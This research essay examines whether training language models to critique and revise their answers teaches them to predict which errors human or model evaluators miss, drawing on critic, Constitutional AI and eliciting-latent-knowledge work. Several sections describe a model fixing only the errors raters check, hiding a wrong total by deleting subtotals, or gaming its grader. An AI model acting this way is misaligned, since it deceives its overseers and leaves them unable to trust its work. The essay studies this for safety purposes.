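# Does training a model to critique and repair its errors also teach it to predict which errors evaluators miss?

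## What might a model learn from being trained to critique and revise?

Critique-and-revise training teaches a language model to point out flaws in an answer, to rewrite the answer in response, or both. Developers use it to get better answers and to produce critics, which are models that critique their own or another model's answers to help people check work they could not check well alone.

Critiques and revisions have to be judged by an evaluator, either a person (a rater) or another model (a judge), and no evaluator notices everything. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that models may learn to produce work that looks good to people but has "errors we systematically fail to notice". It proposes training critics as a remedy, but critics also learn from evaluators, so the same worry applies to their critiques.

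### One round of the loop

Suppose a reporter writes in the first line of an article that a town library reopened in 2021 after repairs. Further down, the reporter mentions that the library now stays open later and, several paragraphs after that, that more people visit than before. A model asked for a summary writes, "The library reopened in 2012. Visits have risen because of its longer opening hours."

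Both sentences are wrong, but the first error is easier to spot. Anyone who glances back at the first line will catch the wrong date. The second sentence connects two facts from the article with "because", although the reporter never claims that the longer hours brought the visitors in. A rater who remembers both facts will usually accept the sentence. Human annotators do make this kind of mistake. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people label summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a source, documents summaries that annotators had labeled faithful even though individual sentences in them had no support.

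In each round, the model writes a critique that identifies a flaw ("the library reopened in 2021, not 2012"), then a revision that corrects it. The evaluator judges the critique, the revision or both, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what the evaluator approved.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a single model to write summaries, judge whether a summary has any flaw, describe the flaw, judge whether a given critique is valid and helpful, and rewrite the summary using the critique. In one example, the model had to describe a story's setting and left out that it takes place in a video game. After a critique of this omission, the rewritten summary mentioned the game, Minecraft.

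Other methods split the work between two models. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an "actor" answers and revises while a separate critic comments. The paper distinguishes the critic's ability to tell whether an answer is right from its ability to give feedback that helps to fix it. A critic can have the first ability without the second. For example, it might detect that the library summary is faulty but be unable to point to the "because".

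### Learning from examples and learning from scores

The verdict can reach the model by two routes, and they expose it to the evaluator's oversights in different ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write critiques and the model learns to reproduce them. Saunders and colleagues showed people model-written answers, collected their critiques, and trained a model to predict that text. If the person critiquing the library summary writes only about the date, the model learns from a critique that lists one flaw instead of two. Nothing in the training data marks the omission, so the model is trained as if the summary's second sentence were fine.

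In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used this method to train a critic of computer code. They sampled several critiques of each piece of code, had paid contractors rate them, and trained a reward model to predict these ratings. They then trained the critic to score well with the reward model, so this last step used predicted ratings rather than ratings from the contractors themselves.

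Reinforcement learning lets a critic go beyond the criticisms people wrote down, so a sampled critique might object to the "because". Saunders and colleagues based their work on the assumption that checking a criticism is easier than coming up with one. If that holds here, a rater who would never have spotted the problem may look it up, agree and give the critique a high score. But when a critique mentions only the date, the rater has no prompt to look further and may well score it as complete. One reason McAleese and colleagues give for not relying on ordinary answers is that contractors may have trouble spotting important issues that a critique leaves out. For much of their data, they therefore had contractors deliberately insert bugs, or planted errors, into the code first, so that the person rating a critique already knew of one thing it should mention.

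A remaining error is harder for a rater to notice in a revision than in a critique. If the model corrects the date but keeps the "because" and submits the new summary without comment, the rater sees a tidy text with nothing pointing to the remaining error.

For some tasks, a critic can be trained without relying on an evaluator's opinion. Xi and colleagues use problems with known answers, so they can reward a critic based on whether it judged an answer correctly and whether the actor's revision was correct. A correct verdict established independently of the evaluator is called ground truth. It is easy to get for arithmetic but usually harder for summaries of news articles, because someone has to read the article carefully.

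A more recent system combines several of these pieces. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs:

1. Experts scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. A verifier model learned to give the same scores and to list the problems it found. A further model checked that the listed problems were real, since a verifier could otherwise earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the reasons.
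3. The proof-writing model then had to produce a proof together with an assessment of it. The verifier's score for the proof carried a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the quality of the self-assessment 0.24.

Part of the reward for the self-assessment is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the score the model predicts for its own proof and s is the score the verifier gives. Shao and colleagues describe the aim as making the model "explicitly aware of its reward function". This term rewards the model for predicting the verifier's score, which differs from assessing the proof correctly only when the verifier is wrong.

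### Constitutional AI

The best-known early method of this kind is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) developed at the AI company Anthropic to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. It is named after its constitution, a short list of written principles.

The first stage is supervised. In an example from the paper, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the model complies. The researchers then prompt the same model to identify what is harmful in its reply. It replies that this would invade someone's privacy, and they prompt it to rewrite the original reply accordingly. They repeat the critique and revision with principles drawn at random, then fine-tune a model on the rewritten replies but not on the critiques.

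The second stage is reinforcement learning. A model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. A preference model learns to predict those choices, and its scores serve as the reward for training the chatbot. People still supply the labels for helpfulness, but a model judges harmlessness, so the harmlessness errors that get missed are the ones that model tends to overlook rather than the ones human raters do.

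Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026 and said its approach had "evolved significantly" since the early versions. Claude models now use the document to write training data and rank possible responses, so the evaluator is still partly a model.

### Three possible outcomes

In the library example, a critic might train for many rounds with raters who catch wrong dates but accept unsupported claims about causes. Its learning could take three forms.

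The model may have learned to detect errors in general, whether or not the evaluator would notice them. This critic flags both the date and the "because". It has learned something like the rule that a summary must not assert what its source doesn't support, and it applies that rule even where no rater ever did. It could do this without being able to predict which of the two flaws a rater would catch.

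Or it may have an inherited blind spot: a kind of case it handles wrongly because its evaluator did. This critic flags the date and has nothing to add. Sentences of the second type went unchallenged throughout its training, and it treats them as sound. No picture of the rater is involved. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, use the term in this sense, for a judge's mistaken attitude to a whole kind of question that the model it rewards takes over. (Their judges wrongly reject good answers, where the rater here wrongly accepts a bad one, but the mechanism they have in mind is the same.)

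The remaining possibility is evaluator prediction, the ability to tell which errors a particular evaluator will notice and which it will miss. A critic with this ability recognises both flaws and can also tell that the rater will object to the first and miss the second. It needs to understand both the summary and the rater, and the first requirement is easy to forget. If the critic with the blind spot is asked whether the rater will object to the second sentence, it will probably answer no. That answer is correct, but only because the critic doesn't see the error either, so it has predicted the rater's verdict without knowing that the rater will miss something.

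*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) draws nearly the same contrast in an older thought experiment, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and one component answers people's questions about the vault. A "direct translator" answers with what people should believe, given everything the system has worked out, while a "human simulator" answers with what they would believe from watching the camera. If a thief has tampered with the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. As long as the people who label the training examples make no mistakes, the two give identical answers and training favors neither. When the labelers do make a mistake, training favors the simulator because it gives the same wrong answer.

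In the library example, a translator objects to the "because" and a simulator lets it pass. The critic with the inherited blind spot also lets it pass, but without simulating anyone. Although their internal states are quite different, the simulator and this critic write the same short critique about a date, so a reader can't tell from the critique which of them produced it.

The outcomes can also coexist in one model. A critic might detect wrong names in general, miss the same false causal claims its raters miss, and have a fair idea that raters skip footnotes. Some of this knowledge about raters may predate the training. People often write about what careless readers overlook, so a model trained on enough of that text could guess that raters will miss a plausible but false causal claim, even without any exposure to raters. Showing that critique-and-revise training taught a model to predict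 its evaluator would therefore require evidence that the model predicts better after the training than before.

### Knowing what a rater misses, and acting on it

Evaluator prediction means only that a model has information about what a rater will miss and that this information can affect what the model does. It doesn't imply any particular use of the information, so it needn't be sinister.

A critic that can predict which errors a rater will miss could use that knowledge to help the rater. If it knows the rater will find the date unaided, it could put the "because" at the top of its critique and note which two paragraphs to compare. This would help more than a critique from a model that can only detect errors, which might place the same point after a dozen remarks about things the rater would have seen anyway. OpenAI researchers described a similar goal in 2022, writing that they wanted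 assistants to point out what people don't notice.

A model revising its own summary could use the same knowledge for the opposite purpose. It could correct the date because the rater will check it, but leave the "because" uncorrected since the sentence reads well and the rater won't check that claim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls such a model a "reward-seeker". It has learned to model its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and aims at the grader's judgments instead of the behaviour its designers intended. A reward-seeker needs knowledge of its grader, but a model can have that knowledge without being a reward-seeker, because it may use the knowledge to help or not use it at all.

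A surviving "because" doesn't prove that anything like this happened, either. A model with an inherited blind spot would also leave the sentence in, without noticing the error.

### Why the difference matters

People already rely on AI critics to check work they can't keep up with. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe that AI systems now write more code than people can thoroughly check. At OpenAI, an automatic reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. The reviewer and the code-writing system are the same underlying model, set to different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning "to subtly game or avoid its own checks", but concede that there is no clean way to measure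 this directly.

When the same model writes and reviews code, the value of a clean review as evidence depends on what the model has learned as a critic. If it has learned to detect errors in general, finding none is some evidence that the code is sound. If it shares the blind spots of the people who trained it, its approval adds no independent evidence to theirs, and adding more critics with the same training won't help much. If it can predict which errors people miss, it very likely can do so when writing code too, and the value of the review then depends on how it uses that knowledge in each role.

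The remedies also differ. A blind spot comes from flaws in the training data, so better data should fix it. That could mean giving raters more time, or planting unsupported "because" claims and telling raters where to look. The same measures could help less against a model that puts errors where it expects nobody to look. Raters who have learned to check every "because" still miss other kinds of errors, and a model that tracks what they miss could switch to those.

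## What does the training signal reward when evaluators miss errors?

Let d be the probability that an answer contains a certain kind of error, and let m be that error's noticeability, the probability that an evaluator notices it when it is there. Ignoring false alarms, the evaluator flags the error with probability dm and misses it with probability d(1 − m).

Suppose a model writes short business reports, each with a total and a cited source. In 30% of the reports the total contains an arithmetic slip, and in 30% the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. The rater usually adds up the figures again but seldom looks up the source, so noticeability is 0.9 for slips and 0.2 for false citations. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

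| Error | d | m | Flagged: dm | Missed: d(1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| False citation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Arithmetic slips and false citations are equally common, but the rater flags the slips four and a half times as often. If training matches the model's judgments to the rater's flags, the model learns to treat arithmetic slips as a much bigger problem than false citations. The four out of five false citations that the rater misses enter the training data as examples of sound work.

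Raters also object to things that are fine. If f is the probability that the rater flags an answer without the error, the overall flag rate becomes dm + (1 − d)f. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived the same formula, in different notation, for learning in general from yes-or-no labels that are sometimes wrong. They assume that m is larger than f, so the rater is more likely to flag a flawed answer than a sound one. If m and f were equal, the flag rate would be f whatever d was, and the labels would carry no information about the error.

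### Recovering what the rater missed

From flags alone, a model can learn only the product of how often an error occurs and how often raters notice it when it does. A flag rate of 6% could come from an error that occurs in 30% of reports and that raters notice a fifth of the time, or from one that occurs in 6% of reports and that raters always notice. More labels from the same rater wouldn't help, because both cases produce the same flag rate.

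Medical records have the same problem, an example used in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2018). A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. If it doesn't mention diabetes, the patient may not have diabetes or may never have seen a doctor about it. Similarly, if a rater doesn't flag a citation, the citation may be correct or the rater may not have checked it. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls learning from such records "ill-defined" when the chance of a diagnosis varies between patients in an unknown way.

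A model with its own estimate of d can resolve the ambiguity. If it estimates that 0.3 of reports contain a false citation and has learned that raters flag 0.06, it can subtract to get 0.24, the share with a false citation that raters miss. False alarms make this a little harder. With f at 0.05, raters flag 0.095 of reports over their citations, so subtraction gives 0.205 instead of 0.24. For slips, it gives slightly less than zero, because raters flag more reports than contain a slip. The model therefore also needs an estimate of f, which it could get from how often raters flag reports that it classifies as correct with high confidence.

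The model may not need a good estimate of d for every report. The 2018 paper on unknown labeling probabilities shows that certainty about some cases can be enough if the chance of a label depends on only some of a case's features. Suppose raters are equally likely to notice a false citation whatever is wrong with it. If the model is certain that some reports cite journals that don't exist, the rate at which raters flag those reports is a direct estimate of m, and the model can apply that estimate to citations it is less sure about.

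A model could get an estimate of d from pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text before anyone rates its answers. It might learn which journals exist and what well-known papers found. Some evidence suggests that pretrained models also have a fair idea of how often they are wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all the pretrained models it tested, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.) On mathematics problems, however, pretrained models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned before answering.

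Later training can damage this estimate. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), teaching models to follow instructions and training them on human ratings both worsen calibration, even when accuracy improves. But a model can retain information that its answers don't show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. The relative strength of "yes" and "no" in their output ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones quite well, but the cutoff for answering "yes" was misplaced. Four worked examples moved the cutoff and brought accuracy to about 82%.

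Subtraction fails if the model shares the rater's mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that on questions about common misconceptions, a model's expressed confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, because the model asserted the misconceptions confidently. A rater who holds the same misconception would also miss the error, and the model's estimate of d would be too low to reveal the miss.

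The three outcomes in the library example differ in which quantities the model estimates. A model that detects errors has a good estimate of d. A model with an inherited blind spot uses the flag rate in place of d, so it puts the rate of false citations at 0.06, which implies that raters miss nothing. Evaluator prediction requires estimates of both d and m. Training on flags doesn't force a model to learn the two separately, because it can match the rater's flags using 0.06 alone. The algebra shows only that a model could work out what raters miss, not that any model does.

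### Random and systematic misses

Suppose a careless rater misses half of all errors, whatever their kind. Then m is 0.5 for both slips and false citations, the rater flags both at a rate of 0.15, and the model correctly learns that they are equally common. Bekker and Davis explain that in this situation, ranking cases by flag rate puts them in the right order, and dividing the flag rate by m gives d.

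Without that division, the model would still be too lenient. A critic that objects only when it thinks raters will probably flag an answer will let through one that is 80% likely to be wrong, because raters flag only 40% of such answers. But it would be too lenient about every kind of error, not just one kind.

Noticeability can vary without changing the order of the answers. Menon and colleagues prove this for a broad class of cases in which labels are least reliable where the correct verdict is least certain, as one might expect of human raters. For example, an answer with error probability d = 0.9 and noticeability m = 0.8 has a flag rate of 0.72, while a more doubtful one with d = 0.4 and m = 0.3 has a flag rate of 0.12. The order changes when a common error is hard to notice for an unrelated reason, such as the effort of looking up a source. Suppose 60% of reports contained a false citation,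 which raters noticed 20% of the time, and 20% contained a slip, which they noticed 90% of the time. Raters would flag citations in 12% of reports and slips in 18%, and the model would learn that slips are more common.

More data also helps more with random misses than with systematic ones. Saunders and colleagues note that occasional carelessness in labeling doesn't harm accuracy if there are enough labels, and they treat raters who are misled in the same direction as a separate and more interesting case. Adding raters has similar limits. If three raters each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. But if all three skip the citations because looking them up is tedious, the second and third add very little to the chance of catching a citation error.

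m may also change during training. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which includes a field experiment, found that people who label rare cases systematically underestimate them. Combining several people's labels didn't fully correct this, but statistically adjusting the combined judgments worked considerably better. If the same holds for raters of model output, then as a model learns to make fewer errors, its raters may get worse at noticing the ones that remain.

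Knowing where raters go wrong makes systematic misses much easier to deal with. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyzes feedback that is biased in only a fraction of situations. A learner that can identify those situations can concentrate its queries there and needs only a limited number, although the limit rises as the situations become rarer. A model that could predict its raters' misses could give its developers this information, for instance by flagging citations as something to check.

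### What revision earns

When a model revises an answer, the evaluator usually sees only the result, so the reward depends on which errors the evaluator would notice unaided. Suppose a report contains a wrong total, which the evaluator flags with probability 0.9, and a false citation, which the evaluator flags with probability 0.2. If the model loses one point per flag, it loses 1.1 points on average. Fixing the total reduces this loss by 0.9 points, while fixing the citation reduces it by only 0.2, even though the false citation may do the reader more harm.

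The model could also leave the slip in place and make it harder to notice, for example by deleting the subtotals so that the rater can't add them up. If that lowers the chance that the rater notices the slip from 0.9 to 0.2, expected flags fall by 0.7. Hiding the slip therefore earns more than three times as much reward as fixing the citation.

A model that can fix both errors still does best by doing so, since that removes all 1.1 expected flags. But suppose an attempted repair works with probability p and otherwise leaves the slip as noticeable as before. Attempting the repair then lowers expected flags by 0.9p, while hiding the slip lowers them by 0.7, so hiding is rewarded more whenever p is below about 0.78. A model that often gets long sums wrong would then get more reward by removing the subtotals than by trying again.

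If some revisions happen to drop the subtotals and raters flag them less often, reinforcement learning makes such revisions more frequent, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. The model might learn only that reports without subtotals score well. Whether it also learns why, and so gains some ability to predict its rater's judgments, depends on whether it can tell that the total is still wrong.

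### The human simulator

Christiano and colleagues made a more general version of this argument using the example of a diamond in a vault. When labelers make mistakes, training favors a model that reports what a person would believe (the "human simulator") over one that reports what the system has worked out (the "direct translator").

In the report-writing example, nearly all the pressure to simulate the rater comes from errors that the rater tends to miss. Suppose the component that answers questions gives the probability that a citation is false, and training penalizes the squared difference between its answer and the rater's label. Ignoring false alarms, a translator answers 0.3 and a simulator answers 0.06, so the translator's average penalty is higher by (0.3 − 0.06)², or 0.0576. For slips, the answers are 0.3 and 0.27, so the difference in penalty is only 0.0009, which is 64 times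 smaller.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into two theorems. In the first, the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that the model can learn. Every "robustly capable" model, meaning one that does as well as possible by the training objective in all circumstances, then simulates the evaluator. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and training may still produce a simulator. In the paper's example, a model learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model could have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's opinion, and the difference would appear only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer.

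Both theorems rest on strong assumptions. No real model does as well as possible in all circumstances, and the second theorem applies only to training that has no preference between equally capable models. Real training methods do have preferences, often for simpler solutions, and most replies to the argument try to use them.

A penalty on complexity might favor the translator over the simulator. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while a translator only has to match human concepts such as "diamond" to parts of the system's own model of the world. Christiano and colleagues answer that simulation would eventually be simpler as the system becomes more sophisticated. The complexity of modeling people stays the same, but the complexity of translation can keep growing, for instance if the system represents the world as atoms and the question is how many people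 are in the room.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a penalty on computing time as more promising. The system has already worked out what is happening in the vault, so a translator could reuse that work, while a simulator would have to reason through the scene again from the human's point of view. But if the training questions are easy for people, that reasoning takes little computing time, and translation could take longer than simulation if the system is large enough.

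Both replies also assume that a simulator has to build its model of people from scratch. Christiano and colleagues point out that a system that predicts the world well probably already has a good model of human behavior, which the simulator could reuse. This seems especially likely for language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Reuse weakens any defense that relies on people being hard to model, but Christiano and colleagues don't think it changes the basic problem, since a simulator might be the simpler option even without it.

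In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which made the argument, offered prizes for better ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives a counterexample for each family. Some proposals would penalize a component if another model could use its internal workings to predict human behavior. The counterexample is a simulator whose workings are too scrambled for another model to use.

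Another idea was to penalize abrupt changes in the answers. For example, a thief might put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, moving faster on each attempt until the screen goes up between two frames. A translator reports the theft every time, but a simulator reports it until the last attempt, when it suddenly answers that the diamond is safe. The penalty would favor the translator if similar internal states always stood for similar situations, but a small change in internal state can stand for a large change in the situation, just as adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

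These counterexamples are weaker evidence than they may seem. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible system that defeats it. The scrambled simulator shows that a penalty could fail, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a simulator.

Other replies try to improve the labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better, and training an AI critic to point out how that person might be mistaken. A rater who had not looked up a source could then say so instead of approving the citation, and the missed errors would no longer count in favor of simulation. They expect this critic to be fairly easy to build, because a system that can predict both the truth and people's judgments must have a clear idea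 of where the two differ. They therefore propose using predictions of evaluators' judgments to protect the training data, though they say the labels might need to contain only one confident mistake in a billion.

### Errors that a person could confirm

Critiques let evaluators confirm an error instead of having to find it themselves. In an appendix they label "highly speculative", Saunders and colleagues consider how this affects the training signal by comparing two models that learn from human judgments. The first, a discriminator, judges whether an answer contains a flaw. If it learns from raters who overlook certain flaws, it may favor misleading answers. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the one the discriminator scores highest would then be selecting for misleading answers.

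The other model predicts whether people will find a critique valid and helpful. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A discriminator wouldn't learn to penalize it, because no rater has ever flagged it. But the model that predicts reactions to critiques might correctly predict that a person could verify the vulnerability once somebody described it. A critic trained with that model could then point out the vulnerability.

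Let v be the probability that the evaluator confirms a real error after reading a critique that identifies it. A rater who seldom looks up sources may well do so after reading that a source doesn't exist, so v might be 0.9 for false citations even though m is 0.2. A critic that objected to the citation in every report would then be right, and have the rater confirm it, in 27% of cases, whereas raters working alone flag a false citation in only 6%. A critic that could tell which citations were false, and objected only to those, would have a 90% chance of approval for each objection.

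Such a critic can still learn the wrong things. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognize flaws it can't explain to people, and v would be low for those. Raters might also accept a persuasive critique of something that isn't wrong, which would reward the critic for false alarms. Saunders and colleagues also report a little evidence against the optimistic view. In their test, predicted helpfulness was worse than direct judgments of flaws at telling honest summaries from misleading ones, although they suspect that carelessness had affected those direct judgments more than shared bias had.

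Scores also differ in what they reveal about the evaluator. When a rater approves a critique that names a false citation, the model gets evidence about v but none about m, because the rater might or might not have noticed the error without the critique. Evidence about m comes from cases where nobody points out the error, such as when a critique omits the false citation and still scores well, or a revised report keeps it and passes. The model can recognize these as misses only if it already knows that the citation is false.

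## Do critics trained on human critiques find errors that people miss?

A critic trained to imitate people's critiques can help those same people find errors they would otherwise miss. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a critic on critiques written by a group of raters, then had people from that group look for errors planted in summaries. The raters found the errors 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could read the critic's comments.

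### Training the critic

Contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, did all the human work in the project. They first read passages, mostly short stories, Wikipedia articles and news, and wrote summaries of particular topics in them. A model learned to write such summaries. Labelers then critiqued the model's summaries and rewrote them to fix the flaws. Each critique described one specific flaw and graded it from minor to critical. Finally, labelers judged critiques that the model had written.

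A single model learned all of these tasks together:

| Task | What the model does | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | Summarizes one topic in a passage | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | Predicts whether a summary has any flaw | 31,279 |
| Critique | Describes a flaw | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | Predicts whether a critique is valid and helpful | 41,724 |
| Refinement | Rewrites the summary | 14,323 |

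Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write and critique summaries, so they expected the critic to have whatever information the summarizer had about its mistakes. A separate critic might have missed a flaw simply because it was weaker than the summarizer.

For the critiqueability labels, a summary counted as flawed if a labeler wrote at least one critique of it, and as flawless otherwise. The model therefore learned to predict whether a labeler would object, which corresponds to the flag rate in the business-report example.

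### The assistance experiment

The main experiment used longer passages, where people have more to overlook. For each question, the model wrote one summary and a labeler wrote two, one honest and one with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Six different labelers who had not seen the passage before each critiqued one summary, either with or without help, so that each of the six conditions had its own labeler.

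Raters in the assisted conditions saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. Raters could click to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it. All raters had as much time as they wanted.

Assisted raters listed about 50% more critiques than unassisted raters. They found something to criticize in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54%, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor flaws, often missing content, but assisted raters also reported more major and critical ones. The work took about as long with assistance as without it.

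The benefit was less clear in an earlier trial with a different task. Labelers chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers measured their accuracy against the combined judgment of five unassisted labelers. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough to be noise.

### Could the critic simply have persuaded the raters?

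Raters who list more critiques haven't necessarily found more errors. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied from the model. They may have checked the rest against the passage and found them correct, or kept them because they sounded plausible. Readers of the results can't tell a true critique of a bad summary from a false critique of a good one unless they know whether the summary is sound.

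People do accept false criticism of this kind. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) asked students to justify accepting or rejecting AI suggestions, some deliberately flawed, for their written proposals. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often gave a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding", with no specific reason.

Saunders and colleagues could check the raters' critiques against planted errors. The labelers who wrote misleading summaries had to make them clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to discover. They also wrote down the critique that would expose the flaw. After the experiment, the labelers checked whether the raters had found that flaw and judged whether the raters' other critiques were valid, so a persuasive but false critique could not count as finding the planted error.

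| Result for misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted error | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The margins are one standard error. The gain of 18 percentage points on planted errors is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of critiques that were false also didn't rise noticeably. It would have risen sharply if most of the extra critiques had been false ones that raters accepted on trust.

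However, raters wrote more critiques with the critic's help, so they also wrote more invalid ones. The figures imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.23 without. The critic did not make raters more selective, which matters if a developer plans to lower an answer's score for every critique it receives.

The last row of the table presumably counts valid critiques of flaws other than the planted one, so it is the closest to ordinary use, where no errors are planted. The difference in that row is smaller than its standard error. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the critic helped with planted errors, but very little evidence about whether it helped with the unplanned errors in the same summaries.

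Planted errors can also differ from natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer review, used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers. People who read a sample of 50 judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighboring sentences, which could make the errors easier to spot. This is probably less of a problem for errors that people wrote to be hard to notice, but those may not resemble the mistakes a model makes when trying to write a good summary.

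A more direct test of persuasion would plant errors in the criticism itself. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scoring for teaching videos, did this with 12 expert raters, who scored videos on their own and then again with AI scores in view. The researchers had altered 26 of the AI scores, making 17 too harsh and 9 too generous. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. In such a design, each altered score that an expert adopts is a clear case of persuasion.

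The AI conference AAAI-26 ran a pilot program that added AI reviews to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents valued the AI reviews for flagging technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained about nitpicking and about reviews that misread the paper. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the 2022 finding that critics helped people find more real flaws and also gave them more false or trivial ones.

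### How an imitator can find what its teachers miss

The most likely explanation for the critic's success is that labelers don't all miss the same things. One labeler may notice an unsupported "because" that another overlooks, or notice it in one summary and miss it in the next. A model trained on 15,000 critiques can learn the objection from the cases where a labeler raised it, and then produce it every time, including when a tired labeler would not. Saunders and colleagues describe their result similarly, as using the model to "bootstrap our labelers to be more careful".

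This works for errors that people miss at random, but not for a kind of error that no labeler ever objects to. The paper lists as a limitation that the model, having learned only from demonstrations, was unlikely to produce critiques that no labeler would have written. (McAleese and colleagues later trained critics by reinforcement learning instead.) The planted errors don't test whether the model finds errors that every labeler misses, because the labeler who planted each one knew about it.

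Unassisted raters missed 73% of the planted errors and assisted raters missed 55%, so the critic helped people find only about a quarter of the errors they would otherwise have missed. When assisted raters still missed an error, the critic may not have mentioned it, or may have mentioned it without convincing them.

The result is therefore evidence that the critic finds errors that one person misses on one occasion, but not that it could tell which errors the rater would miss. The critic's task was to describe flaws, and a critic with no information about raters could have produced the same gain, because any list of real flaws will include some that a particular rater has overlooked. The labelers who wrote the misleading summaries, however, did have to predict what readers would miss, and they did it well enough that unassisted raters missed nearly three quarters of the errors.

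The model learned a helpfulness score that predicted whether a labeler would accept a critique after reading it. But as with the false citations in the business reports, a high chance that a rater will confirm an error doesn't show whether the rater would have found it alone. Sorting critiques by this score puts a wrong date near the top of the list, even though most raters would have noticed it without help.

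### Detecting a flaw and describing it

Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether the critic reported every flaw that the model could detect. They compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating between good and bad answers, and critiquing answers. To put these on one scale, they measured how much each ability improved the choice between two answers:

1. For generation, they took one of the model's answers at random.
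2. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and they kept the one that its critiqueability score rated as less likely to be flawed.
3. For critiquing, the model wrote two answers and a critique of each. A person judged how valid and severe each critique was, and they kept the answer with the less severe one.

This method is called best-of-2 selection. One way to score it is to count how often people prefer the selected answer to one drawn at random from the same two. Random selection scores 50%, and even perfect selection scores only 75%, because half the time the random draw is also the better answer, and that tie counts as half a win.

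If discrimination selects better answers than critiquing does, the model seems to detect flaws that its critiques don't convey. The researchers measured this difference for summaries and for several artificial tasks where a program can check the answers:

- In addition, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique names a wrong digit and its correct value.
- In 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, the model has to make a set of conditions true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. A critique names a condition that fails.
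- In RACE, a reading test, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a text, and a critique names a wrong answer and gives the right one.

Discrimination did better than critiquing on summaries and 3-SAT, and worse on addition and RACE. As models got larger, the gap between the two stayed about the same for summaries. It may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but the trend on RACE was the opposite. OpenAI concluded at the time that models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate".

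The negative results can be explained by how the critiques were scored. Suppose the model can detect that a sum is probably wrong but can't locate the error. As a critic, it can guess a digit, and the checking program will confirm the guess if it is right. As a discriminator, it gets no such help. The critiquing score therefore reflects some help from the checker as well as the model's own ability. Saunders and colleagues suspected that critiquing would fall below discrimination on these tasks if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they didn't investigate this.

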